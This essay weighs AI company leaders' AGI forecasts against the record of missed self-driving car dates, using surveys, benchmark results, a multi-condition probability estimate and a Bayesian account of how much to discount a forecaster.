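OpenAI's other forecast was too cautious. In November 2025 it expected AI to be capable of very small discoveries in 2026, and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In May 2026 one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's well-known 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the most prestigious in mathematics. That significant discovery came more than a year before 2028.

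### Agents and office work

Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". For most of 2025 they did not. In October, Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of self-driving, called agents "slop" and said they would need another decade. That changed at the end of the year with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In December, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

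Altman was therefore right about agents with only a few weeks to spare, and only for software. If revenue is a guide, the effect on what companies produced came later. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to over $50 billion by July 2026, so customers evidently valued what they were getting.

Suleyman forecast in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months. Revenue does not show how much of that work AI has taken over. Ten months later, the strongest evidence for his forecast comes from programming, where a computer can check whether the work succeeded. Wiblin argues that AI companies train their models most effectively on tasks of that kind. Much of what a lawyer or a project manager does has no automatic check.

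### Which leaders moved their dates?

Unlike Musk, Amodei has not moved his date for powerful AI. In early 2025 he thought it would quite likely arrive within two to three years. In a January 2026 essay he wrote that it could be one to two years away, though possibly much longer. Both ranges run from about the start of 2027 to the start of 2028. OpenAI has also kept its March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher. Altman's broader forecast is that AGI will arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

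Hassabis has set a harder test for AGI than most. In 2025 he said it should be able to invent an important conjecture, such as "a new Riemann hypothesis", and not only prove existing ones. He estimated that this was three to five years away, which means between 2028 and 2030.

Most of these leaders were raising money around the time they spoke. Musk gave his April 2024 forecast in an interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a large investor in Tesla. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round the following month. Anthropic announced $3.5 billion of new investment a week before Amodei's forecast about code, and it raised another $30 billion in February 2026, a few weeks after Davos. Altman set his goals for an AI intern and an AI researcher on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate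 AI researcher’ by 2028*.

This timing is weak evidence of a sales pitch, because AI companies have been raising money almost continuously, so nearly any statement would fall close to a deal. Even OpenAI's forecast about small discoveries, which was too cautious, came nine days after the restructuring.

### Mathematics came early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. In the late summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts when AI would solve another or substantially help to. Their median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). If the chance rises evenly between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50 per cent in about 2037, eleven years after OpenAI solved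 Navier–Stokes, one of the seven problems.

In January 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and gave a timeline of a year or a year and a half. The experts who gave high probabilities often cited this forecast as concrete evidence, while the others mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Hassabis was wrong about which company would succeed, but his date was only about two months too early.

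Some of the estimates were low because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which several forecasters thought ruled out the early dates whatever AI could do. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is even stricter because it requires an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

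The forecasters were surprised again within three months. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

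In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner companion asked him, the evening before the announcement, whether such a proof was still several years off. He says he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

### Benchmarks and surveys

A single surprise proves little, because an event with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. But forecasters had underestimated AI in mathematics before. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

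| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, reading comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with a result, a formula that continued the existing trend did better than the typical individual forecaster.

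Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Respondents who expected rapid progress predicted benchmark results more accurately than the others.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
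| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters' largest mistake was on revenue, which was nearly twice what they predicted. Their $4.7 billion starting figure was a few months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even an up-to-date one would have led them to forecast about $19 billion at most. One entrant scored her own answers in Planned Obsolescence and found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She noted that this was the opposite of the usual belief that AI's abilities exceed its usefulness.

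Some outsiders expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months.

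Larger groups of experts keep moving their dates earlier, whereas Musk kept moving his self-driving dates later. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. They gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2047, thirteen years earlier than researchers had said a year before.

The most recent expert forecasts may also be too slow. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert expected the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure. The experts expected AI to reach eight hours in 2030. If the measure has kept doubling every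 four months, as Wiblin says the 50 per cent version has, AI passed eight hours in October 2026.

These experts remain far more cautious than company leaders about AGI. The survey defined it as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar gap the year before, when the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders were saying.

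## How far should claims about AGI dates be discounted?

The leaders of the big AI companies expect AGI by about 2030, while the typical outside expert expects it decades later. People who side with the experts often point to self-driving cars. Their argument has five steps:

1. Companies with products to sell gave confident dates for driving, which is a much narrower task than everything people do with their minds.
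2. Most of those dates were wrong, and Tesla's stayed wrong for a decade.
3. Being wrong cost Tesla little. It kept its customers and its high share price, and its investors lost in court.
4. AI companies also need to attract customers, staff and investors.
5. Their dates for AGI therefore deserve less weight than the same dates from someone with nothing to gain.

This argument gives a good reason to trust the companies less, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away. The third step also fits Tesla better than Argo AI or Cruise, whose owners stopped funding them. Timothy B. Lee (2025) made a similar comparison in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, writing that the mood of the AI industry reminded him of the self-driving industry in 2018, when he had thought driverless cars were about to become a large business.

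In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks drew a much stronger conclusion. He reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence could drive a car, so AGI cannot arrive before self-driving does. Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, had just said that driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off, which means 2049 at the earliest. He himself had guessed 2200, and he wrote that he wished he had said 2300.

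The argument is valid, but it depends on the forecast about cars. A reader commented that Urmson had expected small deployments within five years, followed by a gradual phase-in over 30 to 50 years. On that reading, he meant how long it would take to replace human-driven cars, and the software could work long before that. Brooks replied that Urmson was clear that Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. Even so, the argument assumes that nobody builds AGI first. If someone built it in 2035, it could learn to drive, and the forecast for cars would be wrong too.

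### A probability below 1 per cent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the most detailed case of this kind in June 2023, in a paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. They estimated the chance that "transformative AGI", roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, would arrive by 2043. They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each, assuming the ones above it had been met.

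| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms good enough for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Work equal to a person's costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
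| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The self-driving record supports the first two estimates. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 dated forecasts about self-driving and judged 27 of them too optimistic. They took this as a warning that AI researchers might also be overconfident about algorithms for AGI. In the online discussion of the paper, Sanders used driving to explain why learning might be slow. DeepMind's AlphaZero program could master Go by playing against itself because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell who has won. Driving simulations are only approximate, and the most informative feedback comes from real crashes, which companies try to avoid. Companies therefore had to send out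 fleets and pay people to supervise them, and the cars still learned more slowly than teenage drivers do.

If self-driving had gone perfectly and both estimates rose to 100 per cent, the total would rise about fourfold, from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent. That would make the paper's title wrong, but the other eight conditions would still make AGI by 2043 very unlikely. Most of the pessimism comes from computing costs, chips, robots and possible disasters, so a reader who rejects the comparison with cars still has to answer most of the paper. Accepting the comparison also does not commit a reader to a figure below 1 per cent.

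Critics mostly attacked the other parts. One commenter in the same discussion objected that the paper treats conditions as separate hurdles even though they can make up for one another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would reduce the need for cheap chips. The commenter compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2. Sanders replied that each probability already assumes success on the earlier conditions. Multiplying them therefore gives the correct chance that all ten conditions hold, but this equals the chance of AGI only if all ten are necessary, which is what the two sides disagree about.

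Several of the estimates look different after three and a half years. AI has since proved famous theorems, so the 60 per cent estimate for the algorithms looks low. Running costs may be closer to the target than the 16 per cent estimate implied. OpenAI's figures for August 2026 imply a cost of very roughly $25 per hour of agent work, or more if a few heavy users pull up the average. But people had to step in on more than half of the agents' longer tasks, so an hour of an agent's work is not yet worth an hour of a person's.

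Waymo's expansion does little to weaken the paper's argument, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in a footnote that success in self-driving this decade would not surprise them. Their definition of AGI is also more demanding than those of most company leaders. An AGI that only has to do work at a computer does not need robots. Removing the robot condition, along with the two supported by evidence from self-driving, gives a probability of 2.8 per cent.

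### Office work can tolerate mistakes

Driving may be a poor guide to other work because a driver can't take back a mistake, while software engineers can test their code before anyone uses it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes this point in *Self driving car bets* (2023). He also doubts that driving is an easy problem that AI should have solved first. Evolution made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving feels easy to us, but it could be as hard for a machine as science or engineering.

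An unreliable AI model can still save time if its work is quicker to check than to do. Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write, and a model's draft is good enough 80 per cent of the time. If checking a draft takes ten minutes and a person rewrites the bad ones from scratch, the average report takes 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes of a person's time, a saving of almost two-thirds. But a car that drives correctly 80 per cent of the time saves its driver no time, because the driver has to watch the whole trip.

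This reply is strong for forecasts about useful AI but weaker for forecasts about AI that replaces people. The saving in the example depends on the person who does the checking. Without that person, errors build up over long tasks, so the difference between supervised and unsupervised driving also applies to office work. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete twenty steps without an error only 36 per cent of the time, unless it notices and fixes its own mistakes.

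Epoch AI has tested how close AI models are to working unsupervised, using jobs that its own staff do. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had handed it in.

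Some of the failures came from inadequate checking. In an experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models, when a careful researcher would have suspected the setup.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published results for six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task (Kelly Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

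These results show that research work also requires more reliability than the models have. But Epoch AI is a single small employer with high standards, and its test leaves out some work that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The best score also rose from 65 to 82 per cent in about a month. If the two rounds are comparable, that is fast progress, though the remaining requirements may be the hardest.

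Sanders's contrast between Go and driving helps sort these cases. Mathematics with a proof-checking program is like Go, because a computer can try millions of ideas and learn immediately which ones work. AI achieved big results in mathematics years before most forecasters expected. Planning a research project or running a café is more like driving, because feedback is slow, costly and hard to simulate. Wiblin lists the nature of this gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

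### Software needs no fleet

A robotaxi company has to buy cars, map streets, staff depots and, in some states, get permits, while an AI company can release a new model to customers everywhere on the same day. AI companies therefore avoid one cause of delay, which may explain why forecasters underestimated their revenue by almost half in 2025.

The argument that AI, unlike self-driving cars, doesn't need fleets or permits mostly concerns how quickly AI spreads, while most AGI forecasts are about when AGI will exist. Fleets and permits also don't explain Tesla's missed dates, because Texas had let it run driverless cars since 2017. Some AI work will also need permission. A hospital can download a new model in a day, but it can't let the model prescribe drugs alone until the law and its insurers allow it.

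A better version of this reply is that a car limits computing power, and making a neural network bigger has been one of the most reliable ways to improve it. A commenter on *Self driving car bets* worked through the numbers for a Tesla Model 3. The self-driving chip used about 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, which is less than 1 per cent of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer using ten times the power would take about 6 per cent of the car's range, and one using a hundred times would take most of it. A model in a data centre doesn't run on a battery, and it can spend a minute on a hard question, which a car at 70 miles per hour cannot do.

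### AI can help to build AI

AI models now write much of the code at the companies that build them, whereas driving software does not write its own next version. If AI models also took over the research, progress could speed up in a way that self-driving never did, and past delays in self-driving would be a poor guide to AGI dates. The critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this the most likely route to AGI if physical skills proved hard to learn, and Sanders accepted that it was possible.

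There is little sign so far that AI can do AI research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

Automating part of AI research speeds up the whole by less than it speeds up that part. Suppose AGI needs four more years of research at the present pace, half of it spent on coding and analysis and half on waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, those two years shrink to about ten weeks, but the other two remain, so AGI arrives in 2.2 years instead of four. That would still be a large change, and no self-driving forecast had to allow for anything like it.

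### Self-driving arrived late, and some people saw it coming

Driverless taxis exist, but they arrived later than companies predicted. Waymo, Baidu, Zoox and Aurora ran between one and five years behind their own forecasts. If AGI slipped by the same amount from a forecast of early 2027, it would arrive between 2028 and 2032, still far earlier than most experts expect. But that range leaves out the companies that gave up and Tesla's promise to its owners, which is still unfulfilled after more than ten years.

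Christiano's bets show how someone can learn from such a delay without giving up on the technology. In 2016 he gave a 60 per cent chance that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023, and he made about a dozen bets at even odds, which he lost. He now thinks that 30 to 40 per cent would have been reasonable and that 10 per cent would have been as bad as 60. When asked for a new forecast, he gave a median of two and a half years, which pointed to early 2026. Waymo passed ten cities later that year, so this forecast was off by months.

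He did not apply the full self-driving delay to his AI forecasts. In 2023 he put the chance of transformative AI by July 2033 at 30 per cent. He said his experience with self-driving cars had made him somewhat more sceptical, but that his forecasts about AI in general had been too early about as often as too late.

### Does Musk's record count against anyone else?

Much of the evidence about missed dates comes from Elon Musk, whose habits may be weak evidence about Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis. Amodei has not kept moving his date, and OpenAI has sometimes been too cautious. But Google, Ford, General Motors, Uber and Lyft were also too optimistic about self-driving cars, so the problem extended well beyond Musk.

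Christiano adds a distinction between executives and engineers. In 2016 he asked three people who worked on self-driving cars about his forecast, and all of them thought even odds were crazy. But in 2023 the AI researchers he most respected mostly thought his 30 per cent was too low. Three people are a tiny sample, and he selected the AI researchers by his own judgment of them. Still, Tesla's staff also expected less than Musk did when they spoke to California's DMV.

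AI companies' employees seem closer to their leaders' views. Wiblin lists a statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, that calls for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development. People who only wanted to raise the value of their shares would have little reason to ask for this. The statement suggests that many of the signatories sincerely expect rapid progress, but they could still share the same mistake.

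### One discount for the speaker, another for the technology

The history of self-driving suggests two kinds of discount, and confusing them leads to errors. A **speaker discount** applies when a claim is weak evidence because of who made it. Musk would probably have said "next year" whether or not his cars were nearly ready, so his saying it was weak evidence that they were. A **technology discount** accounts for how long this kind of problem usually takes, and it applies even to an honest forecaster with nothing to sell.

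The volunteers on Metaculus who expected a driverless truck to cross the United States by 2020 had nothing to gain from their forecast, but they still underestimated the problem. Their date needed discounting only for the difficulty of the technology. *The AI progress paradox* suggests this happens because some problems, including self-driving and AGI, "only reveal themselves gradually". Engineers solve what everyone thought was the main obstacle and then find smaller ones that it had hidden.

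The technology discount should be large for messy jobs in the physical world. Applying one to mathematics would have been a mistake since at least 2022, because forecasters were already underestimating progress there. The speaker discount should be smaller for someone who publishes a test, keeps the same date for years and sometimes underestimates progress than for someone who changes the date every year.

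### What a forecast is worth

You can use Bayes' rule to calculate the speaker discount. Suppose that before hearing any forecast, you think AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years. This starting figure, called the prior, should already include any technology discount. Then a company leader says AGI will arrive "within two years". How far that should change your estimate depends on how often this person would say it if it were true and how often they would say it if it were false.

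chance it is true = (prior × rate when true) / (prior × rate when true + (1 − prior) × rate when false)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such situations, AGI arrives within two years in 100. An eager source predicts "within two years" in 95 per cent of the cases where AGI does arrive by then and in 90 per cent of the cases where it doesn't. For a careful source, the figures are 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

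| | Eager source | Careful source |
|---|---|---|
| Says it, and AGI arrives in time | 95 | 80 |
| Says it, and AGI does not | 810 | 180 |
| Chance that AGI arrives in time, given the forecast | 95 / 905 = 10.5% | 80 / 260 = 31% |

When AGI is coming, the eager source is more likely than the careful one to predict it, but its forecast raises your estimate by only half a percentage point. The careful source's forecast triples your estimate because that source seldom raises a false alarm. Even then, AGI within two years remains less likely than not.

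A source that usually predicts early arrival is more informative when it declines to do so. If it won't say "within two years", the chance of arrival in that time falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. By the same reasoning, Tesla's more guarded tone in July 2026 was more informative than Musk's usual optimism.

The prior affects the result separately from the reliability of the source. If the history of self-driving persuades you to start at 5 per cent instead of 10, a claim from the careful source raises your estimate to 17 per cent instead of 31. Someone who lowers the prior because car companies were biased, and then also discounts the AI leader's claim for bias, counts the same evidence twice.

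Agreement among several AI leaders may add little to one leader's claim, because they read the same results, hire from the same pool of researchers and compete for the same investors. One careful source would raise an estimate from 10 per cent to 31 per cent. A second would raise it to 64 per cent if its reasons were independent, but would leave it at 31 per cent if it only repeated the first.

Musk's false-alarm rate on self-driving was close to 100 per cent, because from December 2015 he never gave a date more than about two years away. Nobody knows the true rates for leaders of AI companies, because they have not been forecasting AGI for long enough to allow a similar count. In 2025 Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away, so he at least does not always choose the nearest date.

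The calculation also needs a fixed definition of AGI, and people are already stretching the term. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Two months later Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called a newer model "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, a definition he said leaves out most actual jobs. A leader who forecasts "AGI by 2028" could therefore claim success without any AI that can do a whole job, much as Tesla could have called its software "feature complete" while drivers still had to watch the road.

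### A worthless forecast is not evidence of a late date

If a source would say "within two years" just as often whether or not it was true, hearing it leaves the probability at 10 per cent. A lower figure would be justified only if the source were more likely to say it when it was false, which would be unusual even for someone selling a product.

Tesla's being years late is a reason to ignore a boastful executive who predicts AGI by 2028. People often go further and conclude that AGI is decades away, which doesn't follow. An estimate of the date has to be based on other evidence, such as how long a task AI can complete, how well it does real work like Epoch AI's, or how quickly those results are changing.

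General opinion swings too much to be a safe substitute for that evidence. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts that AGI would arrive soon became popular in late 2024 and early 2025 and then fell out of favour. In early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Over the same period, AI improved fairly steadily.

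### The cost of ignoring a true warning

The effect of a mistaken discount depends on the decision the forecast is used for. Suppose a government could spend $4 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI arrived within two years and would otherwise be wasted. The preparations are worthwhile if the chance of AGI arriving by then is above 4/20, or 20 per cent. The government should go ahead if it relies on the careful source, which puts the chance at 31 per cent, but not if it relies on the eager one.

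If it mistakes the careful source for an eager one, it does nothing and gives up about $2.2 billion on average. If it makes the opposite mistake, it loses an average of $1.9 billion, because it spends $4 billion for an average benefit of $2.1 billion. These average losses are similar, but a false alarm costs at most $4 billion, while ignoring a warning that proves true costs $16 billion. The source hardly matters for a cheaper measure. A $1 billion plan with the same benefit would be worthwhile at any probability above 5 per cent, so the prior alone would justify it.

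False alarms do harm too. A young person who gave up on driving trucks in 2017 because of self-driving forecasts for 2020 would have lost years of wages for nothing. People also stop listening after repeated false alarms. When a predicted outcome would be harmful, it makes sense to act on the forecast at a lower probability, but the harm doesn't make the forecast more likely to be true.

Self-driving cars and AGI differ most in how easily a sceptic can recover from being wrong. Someone who distrusted Musk in 2016 and didn't spend $3,000 on Tesla's self-driving software could still buy it later. A government that waits until AGI has plainly arrived would have to write its rules afterwards, which could take years. California's case over Tesla's product names alone took more than four.
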